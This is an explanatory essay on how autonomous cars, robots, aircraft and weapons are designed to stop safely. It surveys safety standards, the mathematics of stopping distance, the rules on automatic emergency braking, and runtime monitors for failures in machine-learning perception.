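# Safe Stopping in AI-Driven Vehicles, Robots, Weapons and Infrastructure: What "Dead-Stop" Safety Means and How Standards Specify It

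## What "stopping safely" means

Safe stopping is the part of safety engineering that deals with how a machine abandons its task without hurting anyone. If a machine has a driver or operator, that person does much of this work by noticing that something is wrong, taking over, and parking, landing or pressing a button. An autonomous machine, such as a driverless car, a warehouse robot, a drone or a missile, needs a response that works when nobody is at the controls. Engineers' terms for this response and the condition it leads to include "emergency stop", "safe state" and "minimal risk condition". "Dead stop" is an informal phrase for a guaranteed halt. It has no settled technical meaning, and none of the standards discussed here defines it.

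Whether a halt is safe depends on the machine. Suppose that the same failure, the loss of all sensor data, strikes five of them.

If a lift's controller stops receiving the car's position or speed, it should cut the motor. Springs clamp the brake shut whenever the current holding it open stops, so the car halts in the shaft and the passengers can wait safely for help unless the building is on fire. A factory robot arm is nearly as easy to stop safely. It halts, its joints lock, and unless it has pinned someone, the only loss is some production. A car in the fast lane of a motorway can also stop, but it then becomes an obstacle to traffic moving at 120 km/h, and its passengers cannot safely get out. An aircraft in cruise cannot stop, so it has to keep flying, on standby instruments or a pilot's view of the horizon, until it can land. An air-defence missile in flight can neither stop nor land.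 It either flies on unguided or blows itself up, and in both cases debris falls somewhere and the weapon it was meant to intercept keeps coming.

### Three readings of "dead stop"

In the crudest sense, stopping safely means cutting the power at once. This works for a lift because its brakes are designed to engage when the power goes off. Many robot arms have similar brakes, but a heavy arm at full speed travels a little further before they stop it, and a gripper that needs power may drop its load. Machinery standards therefore classify stops by when the power goes off. Cutting the power in an airliner shuts down the engines and leaves the crew to glide. Most air-defence missiles burn solid fuel, which nobody can shut off once it ignites.

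A moving car keeps rolling when its power is cut, so it needs a mechanism that applies the brakes when power is lost. *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, describes a prototype. It is designed to stop the car without any working electronics after a failure, because a lightning strike or an electromagnetic pulse can knock out a circuit and its backup together. The car stores hydraulic pressure behind a lock valve, which stays shut as long as the electronics send a regular "watchdog" signal. If the signal stops, the valve opens and the pressure brakes the car to a halt.

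The difficult part is deciding how hard the car should brake. Full braking is usually safest in slow city traffic on a dry road, but it risks a rear-end collision on a motorway with a car close behind, or a skid on a wet surface. A second valve therefore controls the brake pressure. While the electronics still work, a planning unit resets this valve at least every 250 milliseconds, each time on the assumption that the failure will happen before the next reset. The valve takes about 50 milliseconds to move, so the planner also has to allow for a failure during the movement. A light lock holds the steering wheel in its last position, which keeps the car on a predictable arc. Beyerer and colleagues tested the system on closed roads and in simulated traffic. It makes the car's response to a power cut far less harsh, but it cannot freely choose where the car stops, so a car in a fast lane may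 well stop there.

In a second sense, a dead stop means bringing the machine to a standstill under control, which requires some part of the system to still work. A robot arm can brake along its planned path using the position sensors in its joints, but total sensor loss disables those too. Ideally, the lift would creep to the next floor and open its doors, but it cannot do so without position data. The car can make a controlled stop only with duplicate sensors or its last picture of the road. Beyerer and colleagues cite earlier work on the second option, in which a car whose perception has failed reaches the roadside using basic steering and brake control and predictions made just before the failure.

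An industry document, *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), divides the outcomes for automated cars into two groups. A car that can still steer, brake, accelerate and detect objects well enough can leave the lane and park. One that can't, such as a car that has lost every sensor and has no backup, stops in its path. For the aircraft, a controlled standstill is a landing, perhaps an hour away, and everything needed for flight must keep working until then. The missile has no controlled standstill, and the nearest equivalent is flight termination, the deliberate ending of a flight.

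The strongest reading adds a guarantee that the machine will come to a standstill whatever fails. The aircraft and the missile meet this without any engineering, because gravity eventually brings both to rest, which is reason enough to doubt it as a definition of safety. The car could come close, but it would sometimes stop in bad places. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) reports that a malfunction in Wuhan left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the middle of the road. The lift and the robot arm are the best candidates, but even there the guarantee covers only the failures someone has listed. For example, a brake that engages when the power is cut may still not hold if its linings are worn.

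Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, give the general reason, which is that faults can occur together, so a designer has to consider every combination. A machine with *n* distinct possible faults has 2ⁿ combinations, including the one with no faults, so twenty faults give more than a million. Car makers commonly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which leaves out nearly all of these combinations. A single combination the design doesn't cover is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system. From here on, "dead stop" means only this strongest claim, that every failure ends in standstill or inaction.

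### Safe states, and what happens to the function

A machine's ability to stop contributes to safety only if the machine is safe once stopped. For cars, the most widely used definition of safety comes from ISO 26262, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by a malfunction, risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A robot arm swinging through an aisle is a hazard, and the risk depends on how often people walk there and how badly the arm would injure them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that ISO 26262 counts only harm to people, while UL 4600, a standard written specifically for autonomous products, also counts damage to property and the environment.

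A safe state is then one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system need not be stationary. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of machines that have left the conditions their designers planned for. A submersible that has sunk too deep should rise. A satellite that has lost its orientation or some of its power stays active in a "safe mode", in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and listens for commands. A car cannot quickly leave extreme weather, so its designers need another way to make it safe.

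In a fail-safe design, a failure leads to a safe state without further action by the failed part, as with the lift's spring brake. A fail-operational design keeps a function working after a failure, at least long enough to reach a safe state, as the aircraft must. Stolte and colleagues found that some engineers call a system fail-operational only if it continues its normal job after a failure, while others require only that it keep enough function to reach a safe stop.

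Their own proposal sorts the cases with one number. For a combination of faults *f*, let

- *o*(*f*) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function,
- *o*(*f*) = 0 if it is in a safe state and has ceased its function,
- *o*(*f*) = −1 if it is in no safe state.

A system is fail-safe for a combination of faults *f* if *o*(*f*) = 0 and fail-unsafe if *o*(*f*) = −1. If *o*(*f*) = 1, the system is fail-operational when it still reaches its normal performance and "fail-degraded" when its performance is lower, like a car engine in limp-home mode. The broader sense of "fail-operational" given above covers both cases. A dead stop is used in the hope that *o*(*f*) = 0 for every possible combination of faults. But for an aircraft in cruise, a fault that ends powered, controlled flight gives *o*(*f*) = −1.

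What counts as stopping safely also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of steering by wire, in which two electric motors turn the wheels and no shaft connects them to the steering wheel. If one motor develops a fault and goes limp, it has stopped safely, because it no longer pushes against the other. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the second motor can supply all the required torque, and fail-degraded if it can supply less but still enough to drive safely. A part can therefore stop dead while the car drives on, and a good design often requires this. A claim that something "fails safe" means little unless it specifies which part and which faults it covers. The IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* also treats failing safely as a matter of degree, with procedures for measuring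 this ability on a scale from weak to strong.

An emergency stop is a narrower function that a person starts with a single action, usually pressing a red button, to avert or reduce a hazard from a machine. In all five cases above, the machine could have reacted, well or badly, before anyone pressed a button.

### The vocabulary of automated cars

In road vehicles, an automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated limits. These limits, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions for which its makers designed it. Human drivers use judgement to stay within such limits. Koopman and Widen observe that an ADS has to enforce them itself, and needs an acceptably safe response when a sudden event takes it outside them.

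The usual scale of driving automation comes from J3016, a document by the engineering society SAE International. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) defines Level 0 as no driving automation. Level 1 supports the driver with steering or speed, and Level 2 supports the driver with both while the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the system drives under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4, the system can mitigate risk under its defined conditions without a person driving. At Level 5, it can drive wherever and whenever people can. The levels indicate who is responsible for the fallback, but SAE states that the document is not a safety standard.

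When an ADS cannot continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), which takes the vehicle from the trigger to a stop. The stable, stopped condition at the end is the minimal risk condition (MRC), called the "mitigated risk condition" in the 2026 UN rules. According to J3016, the MRC is meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* notes that J3016 gives no criteria for when a stopping place is acceptable.

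That gap has caused confusion. A draft of ISO 21448 treated the minimal risk condition as the same thing as a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished the two. Stolte and colleagues agree with the technical report, and they seem right, because the lowest available risk may still be too high. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) likewise describes the condition as the one with the least risk in the current situation, which need not be safe. A car stopped in a fast lane may meet the definition of a minimal risk condition while its passengers are in serious danger.

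A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) compares an ADS with a human driver, who may stop in a live lane because a driveshaft has broken or because of a heart attack. People accept a stop caused by a heart attack only because nobody can design humans to do better. Engineers can and do design for failures in an ADS's own software or hardware, so a stop in the lane after such a failure is still a failure, even if it was the best stop available. J3016 has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for the vehicle's response when the driving system itself is out of action.

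### Faults, and failures in which nothing breaks

Sensor loss is a fault, which ISO 26262 defines as an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a system to fail. Other examples are a snapped wire, a dead power supply, and a programming error that crashes a computer. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, covers such faults across industry, and ISO 26262 adapts its approach to road vehicles. Both standards use "integrity levels" to grade how much protection a safety function needs. ISO 26262 sets the grade for each hazard from the severity of the possible harm, how often the vehicle is exposed to the situation, and how well the people involved could control it. Koopman and Widen call the last factor potentially problematic for a vehicle with nobody at the wheel. They also point out that the whole method assumes a system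 will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent.

A functional insufficiency breaks that assumption. Every part works as intended, but the machine still does something dangerous because its specification omitted a situation or its technology cannot handle it. ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", covers these cases and uses the term "triggering condition" for the circumstance that exposes the weakness. In one of Koopman and Widen's examples, a robotaxi was following an articulated bus. Its software detected both halves of the bus but tracked the front and disregarded the rear, and the car drove into the rear half.

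Components that learn from data make insufficiencies much more prominent. An engineer can write down what a brake controller must do, and a tester can check the controller against the text, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Developers instead train a network on examples, and its response to an image unlike those examples depends on statistical patterns that no one specified. The University of Birmingham's *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?* lists ordinary inputs that can disrupt such a system, including a sticker on a stop sign, worn lane markings, and a stray reflection in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. These systems can also react to hazards that aren't there, and IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes cars that brake for a shadow.

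Redundancy, the standard remedy for faults, helps less here because a second computer running the same network on the same image makes the same mistake. ISO 21448 calls for developers to use analysis and repeated testing to search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. Koopman and Widen note that this approach assumes a specification can become complete enough before the vehicle goes into service, which is a strong assumption for public roads.

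A simple circuit can trigger a dead stop when a sensor is lost, because an expected signal is missing, but it has no such cue when the sensors work and the network misreads their data. If the same car were in the same fast lane and its network reported an empty road where a lorry stood, the data would keep arriving, the computers would run on time and the watchdog signal would continue. The lock valve in the hydraulic system that Beyerer and colleagues built would therefore stay shut, and the car would crash.

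## How much time and distance a stop needs

Even if the network in that car had recognised the lorry, the car would have needed enough road to stop. The distance it needed depended on its speed, how soon its brakes acted and how strongly they slowed the car.

### From decision to standstill

Suppose a vehicle travels at speed *v*, and a time *t* passes between the moment a hazard comes into view and the moment the brakes take hold. This delay is the latency. The vehicle covers a distance of *v·t* during it, called the reaction distance. The brakes then slow the vehicle at a rate *a*. If *a* is constant, the vehicle stops after *v*/*a* seconds, and its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so the braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*). The total is

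*d* = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*).

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a latency of 0.5 s covers 15 m before braking begins. Firm braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 112.5 m and 7.5 s. Emergency braking at 8 m/s², which is near the limit of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt, takes about 56 m and 3.75 s. On ice, where a car may decelerate at only 1 m/s², the braking distance is 450 m.

An instant reaction by the computer would therefore shorten the car's stopping distance by 15 m, but the car would still need almost four seconds to stop on a dry road. A circuit breaker can disconnect a power line in a fraction of a second because only its contacts have to move, whereas a car's brakes have to turn all of the car's kinetic energy into heat. Both that energy and the braking distance grow with the square of the car's speed.

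Latency still matters a great deal, because the last few metres of a stop decide whether there is a crash. Suppose two cars brake at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, one with a latency of 0.1 s and the other with 0.5 s. The first stops after about 59 m, and the second needs 12 m more. If there is a wall at 59 m, the second car hits it at nearly 14 m/s (50 km/h).

### Where the half-second goes

An automated car's latency has five parts. The figures here are illustrative and add up to the 0.5 s assumed above.

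| Stage | What happens | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A camera or lidar captures the scene and delivers the data | 100 ms | 3.0 m |
| Perception | Software detects the object and confirms it in a second frame | 200 ms | 6.0 m |
| Planning | Software chooses to brake and works out how hard | 50 ms | 1.5 m |
| Communication | The command travels to the brake controller | 10 ms | 0.3 m |
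| Actuation | The brakes build up pressure | 140 ms | 4.2 m |

*Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles* (Yu et al., 2020) reports measurements of these delays on a small passenger vehicle with a top speed of 5.6 m/s (20 km/h). Sensing, perception and planning together took 164 ms on average. Sensing took about half of that time, and planning took about 3 ms. The command took another 1 ms to arrive, and the mechanical parts took 19 ms to start responding. For braking at 4 m/s² from top speed, the formula gives a stopping distance of about 5 m.

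US brake rules cover only the last part of this chain. In June 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, proposed changes to its brake standard for cars without pedals. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the stopping distance of such a car would be measured from the moment the driving system transmits its electronic brake command, rather than from the moment a foot presses the pedal. Both starting points make sense for testing brakes, but they exclude the time needed to detect a hazard, so a car with excellent brakes could pass even if its software took two seconds to detect a lorry.

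### Average and worst case

The 164 ms is an average, so a car designed around it will sometimes stop too late. The longest delay Yu and colleagues recorded was 740 ms, which increases the stopping distance of their slow vehicle from about 5 m to about 8 m. At 30 m/s, the same extra delay would add about 17 m to the stopping distance.

Engineers of safety-critical software therefore ask for the worst-case execution time, the longest time a program can take for any input and any state of the hardware. Testing cannot establish it, because tests may miss the slowest run. For a simple brake controller on its own processor, engineers can instead analyse every path through the program and calculate an upper bound.

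This is much harder for perception software, and the network is only part of the reason. *Savvy*, a 2024 position paper by Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo, calls the running time of a trained network "very predictable". That is plausible for a network running alone, since many networks perform the same number of calculations on every image. But in a car, several networks usually share a graphics processor and its memory with other programs. One program can evict another's data from the cache or delay its access to memory, and chip makers often don't publish how their processors schedule competing work. A chip may also slow down when it gets hot. The steps after the network vary in running time too, because tracking forty pedestrians takes longer than tracking two. An upper bound that allows for all of these delays at once may be so long that the car would have to drive very slowly.

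Shoker and colleagues propose to give the software deadlines instead. A supervisor estimates how long the car has before a hazard and sets two time limits. The learned component must give its best answer by the first limit, even if that answer is crude. For example, it can report an elephant simply as an obstacle if identifying the animal would take too long. If no answer arrives, a simple response fixed at design time takes over, early enough to finish by the second limit. They had not yet tested the design, which depends on a quick initial sensor reading to start the timing.

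In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not decide that braking was necessary until 1.3 seconds before. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) put the car's initial speed at 43 mph, or about 19 m/s. At that speed, the car was about 115 m away when it first detected her, and even gentle braking at 2 m/s² would have stopped it in about 92 m. With 1.3 seconds left, it had 25 m and needed 23 m to stop when braking at 8 m/s², which left about a tenth of a second for the brakes to respond. However, Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving.

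Shoker and colleagues see this as evidence that the system was built to be precise rather than timely. They are right that it lost time, but slow computation doesn't seem to have been the cause. According to the NTSB's final report, the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. On a faster processor, the software would have made the same mistakes sooner. The better argument for their proposal is that a rule to slow down for any unidentified object ahead might have saved her.

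### The fault-tolerant time interval

So far, the clock has started with something on the road. For a fault inside the car, ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from the fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The time needed to detect the fault plus the time needed to react to it must fit inside this interval:

*T*(detection) + *T*(reaction) < *T*(fault to hazard).

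A car on a motorway can rarely stop that quickly, so the standard also allows the reaction to end in "emergency operation", a temporary mode that keeps the car safe until it reaches its safe state.

In the steering system with two motors and no shaft, the faulty motor this time pushes the wheels to the left instead of going limp. The car is 1.8 m wide and drives in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, so it has 0.9 m to spare on each side. If the fault accelerates the car sideways at 3 m/s², it reaches the lane marking after √(2 × 0.9 / 3) ≈ 0.77 s, which is the interval if leaving the lane counts as the hazardous event.

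Handling the fault might take 160 ms, well inside the limit. The controller compares the motor's actual torque with the commanded torque every 10 ms and declares a fault after three mismatches in a row, which takes at most 30 ms. The shut-off command takes 10 ms, the relay that disconnects the motor takes 20 ms, and the second motor needs 100 ms to build up torque in the other direction. By then the car has moved about 4 cm to the left, and it moves another 4 cm while the second motor cancels its sideways speed.

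The electronics cannot use all of the remaining time, because the car also needs time to recover. If the same process took 0.7 s, it would still finish within the 0.77 s limit, but by then the car would be drifting left at 2.1 m/s and would cross the marking before the second motor could stop the drift. In this example, the corrective torque has to arrive within about 0.55 s. The time available also depends on speed, because the same wrong wheel angle produces four times the sideways acceleration at twice the speed.

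Like the watchdog signal in the hydraulic brake, such a budget offers no protection when a healthy network overlooks a lorry.

### Keeping a safe distance from the car in front

A car that follows another doesn't need its full stopping distance as a gap, because the car in front also needs some distance to stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye worked out the required gap in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines the minimum safe distance between two cars driving in the same direction as

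*d*(min) = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*a*₁*ρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *ρa*₁)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*_f²/(2*b*₂),

or zero if the result is negative. Here

- *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car and *v*_f that of the front car,
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time,
- *a*₁ is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time,
- *b*₁ is the least it will brake afterwards,
- *b*₂ is the most the front car might brake.

The first two terms together give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, on the pessimistic assumption that it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance from the resulting speed, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

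If both cars drive at 30 m/s, with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a*₁ = 2 m/s², *b*₁ = 4 m/s² and *b*₂ = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 ≈ 79 m, or about 2.6 seconds at that speed. If the rear car starts with at least this gap and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small, it cannot hit the front car as long as the assumptions hold.

Critics object to the formula's assumptions. If the rear car is also set to brake at 8 m/s², the required gap shrinks from 79 m to 19 m. If the road is wetter than expected and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 119 m. A front car that hits a stationary lorry also stops far more abruptly than any brakes could stop it. The formula takes both cars' positions and speeds as given, so it does not help if the perception system misses the front car.

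Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no car can rule out every crash, and that a car that always assumed the worst could not drive in traffic. RSS instead aims to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash. They argue that society, through its regulators, should decide which braking limits are reasonable, and that these limits can vary with road conditions. They treat perception errors as a separate problem and propose combining sensing systems that fail independently, so that the systems rarely miss the same object at once.

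The first reply is reasonable, but it makes much of the safety of RSS depend on numbers someone has to choose. The second holds only if the sensing systems are independent. A camera and a radar work on different physical principles, but they may share a power supply or a mounting error, or their developers may have failed to anticipate the same things on the road.

### Automatic emergency braking

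Millions of cars already have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which can react faster than a driver. AEB uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver has not braked or has braked too weakly. In May 2024, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which requires AEB on new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes).

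National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises the standard's main requirements. A car must avoid contact with a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent with a vehicle at up to 90 mph (145 km/h), or with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). In the fastest no-contact tests, the test driver also brakes, but not hard enough to avoid contact.

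A car travelling at 100 km/h with a latency of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 62 m to stop. To avoid a stationary vehicle ahead, the system must recognise it at least 2.2 seconds before the car would hit it without braking. This minimum warning time is the stopping distance divided by the speed, or *t* + *v*/(2*a*), where *t* is the latency, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration. At 50 km/h, it falls to about 1.4 seconds.

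Unneeded braking is a particular problem at high speed. A driver can also avoid a stationary car by steering, and moving 2 m to the side at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. Ignoring latency, braking must start about 0.9 seconds before the collision would occur at 50 km/h, but 1.7 seconds before at 100 km/h. Above roughly 50 km/h, then, a system designed to avoid all contact has to brake while the driver could still steer around the obstacle, and may be about to. It also has to assess objects that are further away, which appear smaller and are harder to place in a lane.

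A false alarm at speed can cause a crash. If a car brakes hard at 30 m/s and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, that driver needs a gap of 45 m even with equally good brakes. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports on an open NHTSA investigation, begun in 2023, into 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks braked automatically with no obstacle on the road. In some cases the truck came to a complete stop in its lane. Truckers have also told regulators that overpass shadows and guardrails on bends have triggered the brakes. The number of complaints is small, and the magazine belongs to a truckers' association that has criticised a proposed AEB mandate for heavy vehicles, but an 80,000-pound truck that stops when nothing is in its way could still kill someone.

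Developers can make false alarms rarer by requiring more evidence before the car brakes, but the car will then miss some real obstacles. Shoker and colleagues list a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla drove under a lorry crossing its path. According to Tesla, the camera did not distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky, and the radar's filter, which removes overhead signs to prevent false braking, misclassified the trailer as one.

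FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false alarms. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) kept both after carmakers asked the agency to reconsider the rule. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other, it passes between two parked cars. The system must not brake appreciably in either. These tests cover very few of the situations a car meets in its lifetime, and neither resembles the truckers' cases involving shadows and guardrails.

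Large manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the standard. In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked a federal appeals court to review it, and the court put the case on hold the following month while the government reconsidered the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline to 1 September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the change, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment. The headline of the agency's announcement, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, wrongly suggests that the extension is final.

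NHTSA bases the delay on preliminary tests in which 2025 model-year cars struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. According to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report republished by Boursorama, the carmakers' alliance argues that the 62 mph requirement is unrealistic and that the standard would make cars brake erratically without substantial changes. The president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB (*Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, 2026).

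That figure doesn't resolve the dispute, which is about how well AEB must work, because a system that performs well in town can fail at 100 km/h. The test results support the carmakers' claim that the standard is hard to meet, but they don't show that it is impossible. A delay would also mean more deaths and injuries, since NHTSA estimates that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year once in force.

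## How a system detects that it must stop

Automatic emergency braking detects danger on the road, while other triggers detect problems inside the machine, such as a crashed computer, two sensors with conflicting readings, or a neural network receiving images unlike any in its training data. Each trigger compares a measurement with a threshold, and each misses some failures no matter how carefully engineers set it.

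### Watchdogs and self-tests

A regular signal called a heartbeat resets a watchdog timer. If the timer runs out, a separate circuit restarts the computer or triggers the stop. Suppose a brake controller sends a heartbeat every 10 ms and the watchdog times out after 30 ms without one. A car at 30 m/s then travels 0.9 m between the last heartbeat and the timeout. A 15 ms timeout would halve that distance, but a single late heartbeat could then stop the car.

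A heartbeat only shows that the part of the program that sends it is still running. If one task sends the signal, the others can freeze unnoticed, so engineers often make the heartbeat depend on every task finishing its work. A "windowed" watchdog also fires when the signal comes too early, because the program may have skipped a step. Neither kind of watchdog reacts to a program that finishes on time with the wrong answer.

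Hardware self-tests detect physical faults. The processor writes a known pattern to its memory and reads it back, or runs a calculation with a known result, and any mismatch is a trigger for stopping. Other circuits signal a fault when a voltage, clock frequency or temperature leaves its permitted range. NVIDIA lists all these checks for IGX Thor, a computer it sells for robots, and says the chip has over 22,000 safety mechanisms. A separate processor with its own power supply and clock collects the errors.

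Diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous hardware faults that the tests detect, is more useful than that count alone. If a chip develops a dangerous fault once in a million hours on average and the tests catch 99% of such faults, one goes undetected every 100 million hours. Timing also matters, because a test that runs only at start-up cannot detect a memory cell that fails during the drive.

### Disagreement between channels

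A second channel that measures or calculates the same thing can expose some wrong answers. If a car has two speed sensors, a comparator might signal a fault when their readings differ by more than 0.5 m/s for 50 ms. The tolerance allows for measurement noise, and the delay prevents brief glitches from triggering the comparator. However, an error smaller than the tolerance goes undetected. The comparison also doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so the car has to fall back or stop unless it has a third channel to outvote the faulty one.

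Comparing two channels cannot reveal a mistake that both make in the same way. *GURU*, a 2026 paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, notes that in the digital control systems of nuclear plants, the main concern about simultaneous failures is software faults common to every identical copy, and the established defence is to design the copies differently. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) applies this idea to automated cars with a monitor that compares different AI perception models. In an initial, qualitative evaluation, the monitor detected inconsistencies between the models, but the researchers had not yet validated the automatic switch to a fallback.

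Comparing sensor readings can also trigger unnecessary stops. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes laboratory tests of an automated golf cart that compared distances from its camera-based object detection with those from lidar. The measured distance to a stationary object varied from frame to frame, and the cart sometimes sent a brake command when the object was far enough away. It then had to stop completely before it could accelerate again. The team proposed waiting for several brake signals in a row before braking. In the same tests, a lidar monitor meant to cover the camera's blind spot triggered braking later than its data justified. The cart was at an early stage of development, and some of the trouble arose because the team had to scale down speeds and distances to fit a small room.

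### Departure from the operational design domain

An ODD monitor compares current conditions with the limits the designers set. In a car, it might compare the GPS position with a map of approved roads, and the rain sensor's reading with a maximum. These rules are explicit, so engineers can verify them far more easily than a neural network.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues built a monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor checks the aircraft's distance from the runway, two angles that describe its approach path, and its roll, pitch and yaw. It rejects the image if, for example, the distance is more than 3 nautical miles or the roll exceeds 10°.

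The designers also limited the network to clear daylight, but the monitor could not check that limit because the dataset had no weather data. A car has the same problem with black ice if none of its sensors can detect it. An ODD monitor also raises no alarm when software mishandles an articulated bus on an approved road in good weather.

### Signs that a learned component is unreliable

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data. The one that Dario and colleagues built measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are). It flags an image if any of these values is more extreme than in nearly all the training images, for example in the outermost 1%. It therefore misses errors on ordinary-looking images and rejects strange images that the network would have handled well.

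A third monitor in the study checks the network's internal values. The researchers recorded the values that accompanied correct detections during training, and the monitor fires when new values fall outside the recorded ranges. They tested all three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of runways new to the network. The network was wrong on about a fifth of the images. All figures in the table are shares of the whole image set.

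| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors catch more than twice as many errors as any one alone, but they still miss half the errors and needlessly reject nearly a third of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this is not good enough for safety-critical use. The figures slightly understate the ODD monitor's performance, because rejecting an image from outside the domain counts as needless whenever the network happens to get that image right.

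The researchers also degraded the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of them, and the monitor of its internal values rejected wrong results on only 5%, probably because the noise disturbed those values too. The OOD detector rejected every image, which is reasonable for heavy noise. But it also rejected every image with medium blur, and the network was still right on 58% of those.

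A more direct approach is to estimate the network's uncertainty. Most networks attach a confidence score to each object they detect, and developers can train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ. A monitor then triggers a stop if the confidence is too low or the outputs differ too much. However, a network may give no score for a pedestrian it fails to detect.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, used lidar recordings of real traffic to test monitors that flag when an object detector has missed something. In 15% of the 6,019 test frames, the detector missed at least one road user in the 50 m ahead of the car. A monitor based on the highest confidence score did worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss but also more that are easy to detect. Their own monitor tracks statistics of the network's internal activity over four frames.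 When it is set to catch half of the frames with a missed object, it also raises false alarms on 24% of the other frames. The false-alarm rate rises to 50% when it is set to catch 80%, and to 76% when it is set to catch 95%. They recommend it only as one signal among several.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares a detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model and rejects the image when the two diverge. On everyday photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, it found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. For unfamiliar kinds of image, the monitor raised the average from 29.1% to 34.2%, although the paper's conclusion claims about the same figure as for everyday photographs. Many of the unfamiliar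 images were drawings or tattoos, which matter little for driving. For rain, snow and fog, theate rose from 66.1% to 71.4%.

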